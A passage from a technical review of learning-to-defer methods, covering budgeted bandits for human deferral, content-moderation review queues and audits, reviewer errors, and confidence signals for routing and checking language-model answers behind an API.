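The first deferral uses 0.5 more than the allowance, so $g=0.167$, $\alpha$ rises to 0.523 and the price rises to 0.687. After the second deferral, the price is above 0.70, the amount the human adds to the chance of success. The learner therefore keeps the third case, even though the human would do far better and most of the budget remains. This is reasonable because the budget can't cover a human decision on every case of this kind. The learner would still have deferred a case on which the human added 0.75. The price moves more slowly in longer runs. With 50,000 cases, $\epsilon$ is only about 0.006.

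### The guarantee

Reid and colleagues compare the learner with the best *static* policy, which defers each kind of case with a fixed probability. This policy is chosen using all the weights and the distribution of cases, and it has to stay within the budget only on average.

Agrawal and Devanur proved that no policy that reacts to the remaining budget can have a higher expected reward than the best static policy, which defers each kind of case with a fixed probability. For any policy that reacts to the budget, one can calculate how often it defers each kind of case over all rounds and use those frequencies as the fixed probabilities. Because the cases in every round come from the same distribution, this static policy has the same expected reward and uses the same amount of budget in expectation.

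With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

$$d\sqrt{T}\;\Big(1+\frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{B}\Big)\,\frac{\sigma L_\mu}{\kappa}\,\sqrt{\log(T/d)\,\log\big(T/(d\delta)\big)} .$$

OPT is the static policy's expected total reward, $d$ is the number of features, $\sigma$ measures the noise, and $L_\mu$ and $\kappa$ are bounds on how steep and how flat $\mu$ can be. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, regret grows as $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. Even without a budget limit, no algorithm can in general achieve regret of lower order than $d\sqrt T$. For a changing pool of experts, Dang and colleagues guarantee regret of order $T^{2/3}$, or $\sqrt T$ if there is little noise. *Reoptimization Algorithms for Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) mentions bounds that grow only logarithmically with $T$ but exponentially with the number of limited resources.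 The exponential growth would matter less here because human time is the only limited resource.

The theorem assumes that the generalised linear models are correct, that every case is an independent draw from one distribution, and that the noise doesn't depend on the case. It also requires a budget above $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$. Agrawal and Devanur's original requires $d\,T^{3/4}$, and Reid and colleagues use this larger figure when they discuss the condition. Their main simulation has 20 features and 50,000 cases, so the two thresholds are about 15,000 and 67,000, the second of which would be enough to defer every case. The actual budget was 8,000, below both. The condition leaves out constants, so it indicates only an order of magnitude.

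The bound is also loose at this size. If all the missing constants are 1, OPT is 25,000 and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 170,000, but regret can't exceed 50,000. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows in the long run, and only experiments can show how much a learner loses over a realistic number of cases.

### Experiments

In the simulations, each case had 20 yes-or-no features and the linear model was exactly right. Over 100 runs with randomly drawn rewards and costs, regret grew more slowly than the number of cases. Reid and colleagues then tried five budgets and compared the algorithm with three baselines:

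- The model decides everything.
- The human decides arbitrary cases until the budget is gone.
- The human decides cases on which the model's expected reward is below a threshold. This baseline knows the model's true expected rewards and uses the best threshold in hindsight.

The algorithm came close to OPT throughout. It hardly beat the threshold when the human was strong exactly where the model was weak, because knowing the model's weaknesses was enough to decide when to defer. It did clearly better than the threshold when the human was better on average and the human's strengths were unrelated to the model's, because the threshold ignores the human's skill and cost.

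#### Packing puzzles

In the first real dataset, 396 people each attempted ten puzzles, in which they had to choose from 18 items the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. On average, they reached 89.5 per cent of the best possible value. The model was a simple rule that keeps adding the item with the highest ratio of value to weight until it has four items or nothing more fits. Its average performance was about the same as people's, but it did well on different puzzles. The cost of deferring to a person was the time that person took.

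Without a budget limit, the algorithm earned clearly more than people or the rule alone. So did a neural version, which replaces the raw features with ones from small networks that keep learning as results arrive. This version did better over time, but the theorem doesn't cover it. With budgets of $T/2$ and $T/4$, regret was substantially higher, which Reid and colleagues attribute to having fewer human results to learn from.

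Regret appeared to grow as $t^{2/3}$, where $t$ is the number of cases so far. At that rate, halving the average loss takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times at the theoretical rate. Reid and colleagues suspect that harder puzzles produce noisier results, which would violate an assumption of the theorem.

The comparison policy, OPT, may matter more. On real data, OPT uses the actual results to pick the better answer on each puzzle, as far as the budget allows. A rule that must decide before seeing the results can't do this unless the inputs fully predict how each person will do. If they don't, its regret against OPT must eventually grow in proportion to the number of cases. The measured rate is therefore weak evidence about whether the theorem holds here.

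#### Distorted photographs

The second dataset, ImageNet-16H, has 4,800 distorted photographs in 16 categories and 28,997 answers from 145 people. The fixed model was DenseNet-161, an image classifier, either in its standard form or fine-tuned on distorted images. The rejector received the model's answer and scores, along with the current person's average accuracy and speed so far. If those averages include photographs that the model classified, the rejector received information that wouldn't be available in real use.

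The algorithm did worst with the standard model and the smallest budget, $T/4$. People often outperformed this model, so a good policy had to get as many human answers as possible by finding the quick ones. Some people took much longer than the median, which the algorithm couldn't predict. The theory also assumes a maximum cost of 1, but Reid and colleagues scaled the costs to an average of 1, so many must have exceeded that maximum.

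#### Comparing the two forms of observation

In all these experiments, the learner saw the model's result on every case. When Reid and colleagues repeated some of them with bandit feedback, they found no significant difference overall. Bandit feedback did slightly worse in the simulation and, with the linear version, slightly better on the puzzles.

The difference in the simulation may be small because a learner with a limited budget lets the model decide most cases, and so already sees most of the model's results. For the puzzles, Reid and colleagues suggest that the richer form led the algorithm to try the human too often. This fits how the bonuses work, since the model's bonus shrinks quickly if the learner sees the model's result on every case, while the human's stays large.

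### A fee instead of a budget

If each consultation has a fixed fee and there is no overall limit, the learner doesn't have to work out how much benefit justifies a consultation, because the fee determines that. Montreuil and colleagues use this arrangement in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, where the experts are forecasting models or simulated sensors. Their method gives no bonus to the free prediction because the correct answer is revealed after every case, so choosing that prediction would provide no extra information.

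They tested six fees on weather data from Jena in Germany. As the fee rose to fifty times its starting value, the share of cases sent to an expert fell from 96 to 0.1 per cent. The method's total of squared error and fees was lower than the best of seven other bandit methods achieved, by 7.7 per cent at the lowest fee and 0.2 per cent at the highest. Most of the advantage probably comes from correcting the experts' answers, which the other seven methods don't do. A simpler rule for choosing experts did equally well on three of four datasets when it used the same corrections.

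### Changing cases and late results

Reid and colleagues motivate their approach partly by distribution shift, but their theorem excludes it, and the algorithm gives old results the same weight as new ones. Suppose the model has been right on 95 per cent of 6,000 type A cases and its accuracy then drops to 60 per cent. The expert is right on 90 per cent and the deferral cost is 0.05, so the learner should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 85 per cent, which means starting at once. But it estimates the model's accuracy by averaging over all past cases, and that average falls to 85 per cent only after another 2,400 type A cases. By then the model has made 720 more errors than the expert would have made.

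The price also relies on a stable mix of cases. It spreads the budget evenly over time, so if difficult cases cluster at the end of the year, easier ones will already have used much of the budget. Reid and colleagues leave continuous adaptation to future work. Mou and colleagues allow the expert's accuracy to change but assume the task stays the same.

*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) allows both to change. The method starts with an archive of every expert's past forecasts and the true values. It learns from this how the forecasts move together, so consulting one expert also updates the estimates for the others. Regret against a policy that may switch experts at every step grows as $\sqrt T$ if the learned models are accurate and the archive or live results are enough to distinguish good models from bad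 ones. On three real datasets, the method had lower costs than eight bandit methods. The internal predictor updates its forecasts as results arrive, so it isn't fixed.

Late results cause a different problem. Reid and colleagues' algorithm updates its estimates after every case, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. The bonus doesn't shrink until results arrive, so a learner that needs 100 results to stop deferring type A would defer every type A case in the meantime, or as many as the rising price allows. Saketos and colleagues model delays by counting an answer towards the estimates only once a human has finished reviewing it.

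### The cost of exploring on real cases

Every exploratory decision affects a real case, and the initial random period alone can be long. In theory it lasts about $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\sigma_0^2$ cases, where $\sigma_0$ measures how much the features vary in their least variable direction. The theory also limits the length of each feature vector to 1, so $\sigma_0$ can't exceed $1/d$. With 20 features, $\delta=0.05$ and the missing constant taken to be 1, the period is at least 9,200 cases. If the learner sends half of these to the human and each uses one unit of the budget, it uses 4,600 of the simulation's 8,000 units before making its first informed decision.

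After that, the learner explores on a larger share of rare cases than of common ones. With $\beta=1$, the learner in the three-type example makes about 100 exploratory deferrals each on types A and C, which is 1.7 per cent of the first 6,000 type A cases but 10 per cent of the first 1,000 type C cases. In a hospital, patients with unusual conditions would therefore be more likely to get the worse option so that the system could learn. This disparity isn't visible in the regret, which is the total loss regardless of who bears it.

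The risk of exploring also depends on which action the learner tries. If humans used to decide every case, an unnecessary deferral gives someone the usual treatment and wastes money, while trying the model exposes someone to a system that may not work on cases like theirs. Bandit feedback makes this exposure unavoidable, because the model has to decide real cases before anyone can find out how good it is. The two forms of feedback gave similar total rewards in Reid and colleagues' experiments, but if the model's result is visible even when a human decides, the organisation can evaluate the model before letting it decide any cases.

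An archive like the one Montreuil, Yu and colleagues use also reduces the need to explore on live cases. An organisation can build one by asking people about old cases with known outcomes, where a mistake harms nobody.

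## Content moderation, where the truth appears only after human review

Reid and colleagues' learner sees the result whenever the model decides a case, so it can use the model's errors to correct its estimates. A platform that moderates posts usually can't do this, because it finds out whether a post was harmful only if someone reviews it. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*.

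A large platform can't have people review every post. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer.

Platforms often send reviewers only the posts that the classifier labels with low confidence. Suppose a platform does this with 10,000 posts a week. In the second week, users adopt a coded phrase that the classifier labels harmless, while the low-confidence posts happen to be a little easier.

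| Classifier's view | Posts | Reviewed | Classifier's errors, week 1 | Classifier's errors, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely harmless | 8,000 | none | 160 | 800 |
| Doubtful | 1,000 | all | 300 | 200 |
| Surely harmful | 1,000 | none | 50 | 50 |

The classifier's true error rate on all posts rose from 5.1 per cent in the first week to 10.5 per cent in the second. On the posts that nobody reviewed, it rose from 2.3 to 9.4 per cent. The platform observes only the error rate on reviewed posts, which fell from 30 to 20 per cent, so the classifier seems to be improving. Reviewing more doubtful posts wouldn't reveal the increase.

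### A queue for reviewers

In the budgeted problem of Reid and colleagues, a human decision is immediate and uses up money. Lykouris and Weng instead model reviewers whose time is replenished, but posts have to wait for review and can do harm in the meantime.

Time runs in short periods, and at most one post arrives in each. A post's *type* $k$ is everything the classifier can tell about it. Its cost $c$ is the harm it does per period, which is negative if the post is benign. People view it for $\ell_k$ periods, its lifetime. The platform makes three decisions:

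1. It provisionally keeps the post up or removes it.
2. It either admits the post to the review queue or leaves the provisional decision in place for good.
3. At the end of each period, it chooses which waiting post the reviewers work on. The chance that they finish depends on how many reviewers are available and how hard the type is to review.

A finished review reveals the post's exact cost, corrects the provisional decision if it was wrong, and adds a label to the data.

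Leaving up a post of type $k$ loses $\mathbb E[\max(c,0)]$ per period on average, and removing it loses $\mathbb E[\max(-c,0)]$, the value of the benign posts. The platform picks the option with the lower loss, $r_k$. A post therefore loses $r_k\ell_k$ over its lifetime if it is never reviewed, and $r_k\min(d,\ell_k)$ if it is reviewed after $d$ periods.

Uncertainty about the provisional decision is a poor guide to $r_k$. Suppose half the posts of one type have a harm of 0.1 and the other half have a harm of −0.1. Their average harm is zero, so the provisional decision is about as uncertain as it can be, but $r_k$ is only 0.05. In another type, 30 per cent of posts have a harm of 1 and the rest have a harm of −1. The platform should clearly leave this type up, yet $r_k$ is 0.3, so reviewing one of these posts prevents six times as much loss if lifetimes are equal.

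#### Admission and scheduling

If the platform knows the cost distributions, Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, admits a post of type $k$ when

$$\beta\, r_k\,\ell_k\ \ge\ Q_k(t),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}},$$

where $Q_k(t)$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting, $K$ is the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest lifetime. The left side grows with the loss a review could prevent. The right side stands for the delay that one more post imposes on the others. The queue thus acts as a deferral cost that rises when reviewers are busy. For scheduling, BACID multiplies each type's queue length by its review speed, picks the type with the highest product, and takes the post of that type that has waited longest.

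Suppose there is one type with $r=0.5$ and a lifetime of 10,000 periods. A post arrives every period, and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. If nobody reviews anything, the loss is 5,000 per post. If the platform admits every post for review, the queue grows by half a post per period, and after 10,000 periods each new post waits longer than its lifetime, so every review comes too late. Under BACID, $\beta$ is 0.01, so the platform admits posts only while 50 or fewer are waiting. Reviewers are always busy and still decide half of all posts. Each reviewed post waits about 100 periods, or 1 per cent of its lifetime. The average loss is about 2,525 per post, compared with 2,500 if reviews were instant and capacity were the same.

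Lykouris and Weng measure regret per period against a planner of this second kind, who knows all arrivals and staffing in advance and whose reviews involve no waiting. The planner divides time into windows of at most $w$ periods, and each window's reviews must fit its available staff. BACID's average regret is at most of order $w\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}+K$. In the example, with $w=1$, the full bound is about 200, and the actual regret is about 25. Reviewing nothing or everything gives regret proportional to $\ell_{\max}$. Lykouris and Weng also prove that, in some settings, every deterministic stationary policy has regret of at least $\sqrt{\ell_{\max}}/6$, so the dependence on lifetime can't be improved in general.

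In a simulation of 500,000 periods, BACID's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods, while the regret of five simpler policies generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. Staffing fell from nine reviewers to two for a fifth of the simulation. One of the simpler policies adjusted its admission rates to arrivals and staffing but ignored the current queue.

### Reviews made for learning

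When the platform doesn't know the cost distributions, it has to estimate them from reviewed posts. The usual approach replaces $r_k$ with an upper confidence bound, so that types the platform knows little about get more reviews. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail completely.

In their second simulation, text posts have a lifetime of 10,000 periods and are harmful half the time. Videos have a lifetime of 1,000 periods and are harmful 95 per cent of the time, though the platform doesn't know this. Even with the most favourable estimate of what a review could prevent, the admission rule lets at most 8 videos wait. The text queue has room for at least 36 posts and stays nearly full, because texts arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. Both types take equally long to review, so the scheduler always picks the longer queue. In 100,000 periods, reviewers saw no videos. The platform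 kept estimating a video's average harm at zero and left every video up.

The scheduler correctly estimated that reviewing a text prevents more loss than reviewing a video, but it did not account for the value of a video's label for decisions about later videos. If the platform knew that most videos were harmful, it could remove them all without review.

Lykouris and Weng's remedy, OLBACID, adds a second queue that holds one post, and reviewers always serve this queue first. A new post enters it if the queue is empty and the confidence interval for the average harm of the post's type extends below $-\gamma$ and above $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a small margin. Such an interval means that the platform can't yet tell whether to keep or remove posts of this type, and that the choice could matter. According to their formula for the interval, about 85 reviewed videos are enough to settle the question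 in the simulation, where roughly 38,000 videos arrive.

Texts never leave this state in the simulation, because their average harm is exactly zero. This matters little here, because texts are also the most useful posts to review. But a short-lived type of post with average harm near zero could waste a lot of reviewers' time.

Leaving out logarithmic factors, OLBACID's average regret is at most of order

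$$w\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}+\frac{K\ell_{\max}}{\sqrt T}$$

plus terms that shrink in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of periods. If some types have an average harm near zero, the bound falls to the level of BACID's only once $T$ exceeds about $\ell_{\max}^{1.5}$. With a lifetime of 10,000, that is a million periods, ten times the length of the simulation.

The theorem allows arrivals and staffing to change over time, but it assumes that each type's cost distribution stays fixed. This assumption would fail if a coded phrase made a harmless type harmful. The theorem also assumes that the platform knows every type's lifetime and review speed, that a post does the same harm in every period, and that reviewers are always right. Another version handles large numbers of types by assuming that expected losses are linear in a list of features and by pooling types that take similar time to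 review. The number of pools then replaces $K$ in the main term.

All of this can be done with a fixed classifier. The platform could use an API's scores as types and learn from reviews whether to keep or remove posts with each score. If the platform had to accept the API's own decision on every unreviewed post, reviews made for learning would be less useful, because they could improve only the choice of which posts to review.

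### Mistakes against abstentions

An earlier paper, *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021), leaves out the queue and studies how many reviews a learner needs to avoid mistakes. The learner either answers or abstains, and it sees the true label only if it abstains. The paper's example is a smart speaker that can send difficult requests to a large model on a server.

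The learner starts with $N$ candidate rules, each of which answers some cases and abstains on others. With a fixed predictor, each candidate would be a rejector. The comparison is with the candidate that makes no mistakes and abstains least. The main algorithm works as follows:

1. It discards any candidate that a revealed label has shown to be wrong.
2. If all remaining candidates agree on a case, it follows them. The error-free candidate is among them, so this is safe.
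3. If they disagree, it abstains with probability $p$ and otherwise gives one of the answers they propose.

Random abstention adds at most about $pT$ abstentions over $T$ cases. Each mistake by a faulty candidate has probability $p$ of being caught, so the candidate makes about $1/p$ mistakes before the learner discards it. With a million cases and $p=0.01$, this means up to about 10,000 extra abstentions and about 100 mistakes per faulty candidate. Lowering $p$ to 0.001 reduces the extra abstentions to about 1,000 at most but raises the mistakes to about 1,000 per faulty candidate. The proven limit on mistakes is much looser, at about 54,000 for ten candidates and $p=0.01$.

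Every algorithm faces this trade-off. Gangrade and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes multiplied by the number of extra abstentions must grow at least in proportion to $T$. This is because a learner with $n$ labels can't reliably detect an error rate below about $1/n$, and an undetected error rate of $1/n$ leads to $T/n$ mistakes.

The comparison with an error-free rule is demanding because a predictor may occasionally be wrong even when it is most confident. The only error-free rejector may then be the one that always defers, in which case the learner could defer everything and still meet the guarantee. All 600 candidates in the experiments made mistakes, so Gangrade and colleagues discarded a candidate only when its observed errors exceeded a set rate by more than chance would explain. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of gas-sensor readings, this version, which the theory doesn't cover,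 came close to the best candidates chosen in hindsight.

### Why ordinary exploration can fail

Random abstention treats all disputed cases alike, although some labels are much more informative than others. In *Online Decision Mediation* (2022), Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar studied how to choose which labels to request. In their setting, a fallible person, such as a junior doctor diagnosing a patient, acts first. The system then accepts the diagnosis, replaces it with its own, or asks a senior doctor, who is assumed to be right. The system learns the correct diagnosis only when it asks the senior doctor.

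With three possible diagnoses, a standard bandit algorithm would have five separate options to try: accept, ask, or impose one of the three diagnoses. If it explores by picking at random, it learns something from only one exploratory action in five, which is asking. The other four risk an error and reveal nothing, because the system doesn't observe the loss.

Optimism makes things worse because it favors uncertain actions, which here are the ones that rely on a prediction. An optimistic algorithm therefore sends fewer cases to review than one that doesn't explore at all. Lykouris and Weng apply optimism to the loss that a review could prevent, so their algorithm sends more cases to review, but it still doesn't account for the value of a label for later cases.

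Jarrett and colleagues' method, UMPIRE, reduces the penalty for requesting a human review according to how much the reviewer's answer should improve the model. To estimate the improvement, it draws several versions of the model that all fit the data so far and compares their predictions. Suppose the average prediction for each of two posts is a 50 per cent chance of harm. For the first post, every version predicts 50 per cent, so a label wouldn't help choose between them and the penalty stays the same. For the second, half the versions predict a 100 per cent chance of harm and half predict 0. One label would rule out half of them, so the penalty falls to zero.

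The experiments tested this on six tasks, simulating the fallible person by randomly altering correct answers. The table gives average counts for 2,000 patients in the Alzheimer's diagnosis task. A missed request is a case where the person and the model were both wrong and the system didn't ask.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Unnecessary interventions | Missed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration over all actions | 260 | 337 | 290 |
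| Random requests only | 220 | 284 | 265 |
| Random requests, as frequent as UMPIRE's | 128 | 211 | 175 |
| UMPIRE | 90 | 130 | 125 |

The third row shows that most of the improvement in accepted errors comes from asking at the right rate, and the remaining difference of 38 comes from choosing the right cases. UMPIRE also had the lowest regret on all six tasks. With a fixed predictor, the same measure could guide a model that predicts where the predictor errs.

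### When reviewers are wrong

All three papers treat the reviewer's answer as the truth, although work on learning to defer usually doesn't. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) uses content moderation as an example, but its system compares moderators' answers with correct labels, which a platform can't do if its only labels come from its moderators.

Suppose that, on one type of post, the classifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time and reviewers are wrong 15 per cent of the time, independently. The platform should let the classifier decide these posts. But it observes only how often reviewers overrule the classifier, which is $0.10\times0.85+0.90\times0.15$, or 22 per cent. Because it treats the reviewers' decisions as the truth, it concludes that the classifier is wrong 22 per cent of the time and the reviewers never are, so it defers. More reviews make the platform more certain of this conclusion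 but can't correct it, because a perfect classifier and reviewers who are wrong 22 per cent of the time would produce the same data.

If the classifier and the reviewers make the same mistakes, the platform instead undercounts errors. For example, when neither understands a coded phrase, they agree, and the platform records no error.

Lykouris and Weng's admission rule would also need to subtract the loss that remains after a fallible review, because $r_k\ell_k$ is no longer the loss that a review prevents. They leave open how to schedule posts among reviewers with different skills. Gangrade and colleagues' main algorithm is especially sensitive to reviewer errors because a single wrong label can permanently eliminate the best candidate. If that candidate answers 100 reviewed cases correctly and reviewers err on 1 per cent, the chance that it is eliminated is 63 per cent. In Jarrett and colleagues'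 tests on synthetic data, UMPIRE's advantage shrank as they added noise to the expert's answers.

A platform can estimate reviewers' errors by giving some posts to two of them. Two reviewers who are each wrong 15 per cent of the time, independently, disagree on 25.5 per cent of posts. From that figure the platform can work back to 15 per cent, and from there to the classifier's true error rate:

$$\frac{0.22-0.15}{1-2\times0.15}=0.10.$$

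This works only if the errors are independent. For errors that reviewers share, the platform needs a better source of truth, such as a small team of specialists. Jarrett and colleagues study a setting with this structure, with a fallible person and a separate expert, but they assume that the expert is always right.

### Random audits of kept posts

The simplest way to find hidden errors is to review a random sample of the posts the system would otherwise have kept. If the platform in the opening example audits 1 per cent of its 9,000 unreviewed posts, it can expect about 2 errors among the 90 audited posts in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. An alarm set at five errors would detect the coded phrase more than 90 per cent of the time and would go off in about 6 per cent of ordinary weeks. Each audited post represents 100 kept ones, so the platform can also estimate its overall error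 rate.

Like any unnecessary deferral, an audit does not make the decision on a post less accurate if reviewers are at least as accurate as the classifier. But it takes up reviewers' time, so other posts wait longer.

Audits measure errors but correct few of them. At a rate of 1 per cent, they correct 1 per cent of the errors on kept posts, and the rest remain unless the platform uses the results to change its rule. Uniform audits also provide little information about rare types. A type that makes up one post in a thousand would appear in the weekly sample about once every eleven weeks. OLBACID's learning queue finds such types much faster, but it stops giving a type priority once the right decision seems clear, so it could miss a later change. A platform could use both methods, or audit little-known types more often and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

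Confirming a very low error rate takes a large sample. If an audit of $n$ posts finds no errors, the platform can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about $3/n$. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it must audit about 30,000 posts and find no errors. At Facebook's scale, that is only two posts per reviewer, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 6 million errors a month.

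At such low rates, however, most apparent classifier errors are reviewers' mistakes. Among 30,000 audited posts, a classifier with that error rate makes about 3 errors, while reviewers who are wrong 1 per cent of the time make about 300. A second, more careful review of the roughly 300 disagreements would remove most of the false alarms, but it wouldn't find harmful posts that both the classifier and the first reviewer had passed.

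## Language models behind an API

A moderation platform can sort posts by its classifier's score, but an organisation that buys answers from a language model through an API may receive only text, or text with a probability for each token (a word or part of a word). The organisation then has to construct its own score to pick out doubtful answers. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of doing this for medical consultations, 11 of which need only the text.

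Studies usually evaluate such a score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5, and scores that rank every right answer above every wrong one give 1. The optimal rule also depends on whether the expert would do better than the predictor, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

| Signal | What the provider must return | Extra queries per case |
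|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | None, or a few if asked separately |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | None |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text | About 10 to 50 |
| Replies to follow-up questions | Probabilities, or text if each question is repeated | About 50, or several times that |
| A second model's surprise at the answer | Text | None, but one pass through the second model |
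| Embedding of the prompt | Nothing | None, but one pass through a small encoder |

### Asking the model how sure it is

*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes three ways to ask a model for its confidence. The model can give one confidence figure with its answer, list two candidate answers with a probability for each, or divide a total probability of 1 among the candidates. A single figure may be based only on the model's top answer, whereas dividing the probability requires the model to assign some to the alternatives. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) asks the model a separate question about a proposed answer, repeats it several times and averages the replies.

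When models state their confidence, they tend to give the same few numbers, so many cases tie and a threshold can't separate them. This matters most when a system must keep false alarms very rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested detectors of unsafe and hallucinated text with false alarms limited to 1 per cent. Using stated confidence, the detectors found only 10 per cent of the true cases, or 15.5 per cent if the model reasoned first. Scores from token probabilities worked better.

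If the API returns token probabilities, one can combine them with the confidence the model states. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses the probabilities of the digits in the stated figure to compute an expected figure. Suppose a model writes "85", but its probabilities for the first digit were 0.6 for 8 and 0.4 for 9. The expected figure is then $0.6\times85+0.4\times95=89$. This assumes that the second digit would also have been 5 after a 9, which the API doesn't show. In tests with Qwen3-32B, an open model, the AUROC was 0.9 percentage points higher with the expected figure than with the stated figure alone, and 4.7 points higher than with the token probabilities of the answer.

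Earlier studies differ on which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking of signals can change with the measurement method, even when the answers are identical. An organisation therefore has to compare the signals on its own labelled cases.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Saketos and colleagues' system, which decides when a human should review a language model's answer, measures confidence by how much the model's repeated answers agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this signal on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Members of a graduate course asked models in OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family each question 50 times. The table shows how much an 80 per cent agreement threshold helps.

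| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer right, all questions | Majority answer right, at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

For gpt-4.1, the threshold removes almost a quarter of the questions and raises accuracy by only 4 points. The model repeats its wrong answers almost as consistently as its right ones. Some of this consistency is unrelated to content, because the models chose option D too rarely even after Ding shuffled the options. A few questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would exaggerate the problem.

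Agreement was still no worse than the alternatives. On 50 questions, its rank correlation with correctness was 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked about its own answer. These differences are well within the margin of error.

Ding also tried passing low-agreement questions to a more expensive model. The best such rule reached 36 per cent accuracy, while always using gpt-4.1-mini reached 40 per cent. The rule often passed difficult questions to gpt-4.1, which was no better at them, the same mistake as deferring type C. Agreement was more useful for saving queries. Stopping once the answers agreed gave the same error rate with about 20 queries per question instead of 50.

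### Follow-up questions

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) ask the model roughly 50 yes-or-no questions after it has answered, such as whether it can explain its answer. They feed the probability of "yes" for each question into a linear classifier, which learns from labelled cases which replies go with errors. The replies needn't be truthful, because the classifier can still use them if, for example, a model says it is confident more often when it is wrong.

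The table gives AUROCs for school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (Code Contests) with two older OpenAI models. Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

| Task and model | One question about confidence | Agreement | Semantic entropy | All follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
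| Mathematics, GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Programming, GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Programming, GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The last column has an advantage because it comes from a classifier trained on labels, while the other columns each use a single number with no training. The comparison is still useful for deferral, since a rejector needs labels anyway.

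If the API returns only text, one has to estimate the answer probabilities by asking each follow-up question $k$ times and counting the replies. Sam and colleagues prove that, with $n$ labelled cases, the error in the classifier's weights is of order $1/\sqrt n+\sqrt n/k$. For $n=1{,}000$, the second term is small only if $k$ is well above 32, which means more than 1,600 short queries per case. In their experiments, a limited number of samples worked about as well as the exact probabilities, so a smaller $k$ may be enough in practice.

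### A second model

A model that is confidently wrong gives little sign of it in its own probabilities. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, therefore have a second model read the answer. If $p_v$ is the second model's probability for each of the answer's $n$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_v(a_t\mid \text{prompt},a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\Big).$$

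In the paper's example, a model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model gives "1942" a low probability, so the score is high and the system flags the answer. The method takes little compute because the second model doesn't generate any text. It requires access to the second model's token probabilities, but needs only the text of the predictor's answer.

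On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the mean AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be larger. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B, the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for OLMo's own uncertainty. On trivia questions, however, the first model's own probabilities often did better. The tests used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the second model was more accurate than the first in every pair in the main results table. An organisation that buys answers from a leading model may have only weaker models to check them with.

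The second model also has to differ enough from the first. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares a small model with a copy that has rounded weights. Disagreement between the copies raised the AUROC by only 0.008 over the model's own confidence, because the two signals were nearly the same. Even models from different companies share errors. Ding found 15 science questions that both gpt-4.1 and Anthropic's claude-haiku-4.5 got wrong. The models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

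### Choosing before anyone answers

All these signals except the embedding require an answer first. A separate encoder produces the embedding by turning the prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts get similar lists. A rejector can then learn from results on similar prompts and choose a model before the user pays for any answer, but it can't detect that a particular answer went wrong.

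Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, use embeddings to choose among 11 language models. The router observes only the score and price of the model it picks. Their method, BaRP, also takes a preference between quality and price as an input. If $q$ is the answer's score, from 0 to 1, and $c$ the price of the query, the reward is

$$r=w_q\,q-w_c\min(c/\tau,1),\qquad w_q+w_c=1,$$

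where $\tau$ is a cap on the price. Dividing by $w_q$ shows that the preference sets a deferral cost. With $w_c=0.2$, a query at the maximum price counts as much as a quarter of an error, and with $w_c=0.8$ as much as four errors. Training draws a new preference for every prompt, so the operator can later change the preference without retraining.

#### How BaRP learns

The encoder stays fixed. Two small networks process the preference and turn everything into a probability $\pi(a)$ for each model $a$. The router draws a model from these probabilities, observes its reward and minimises

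$$-(r-b)\log\pi(a)-\beta H(\pi),$$

where $b$ is the average reward in the current batch. If the reward is above average, the chosen model becomes more likely for similar prompts. The second term rewards $H$, the spread of the probabilities, which keeps the router from settling on one model too early.

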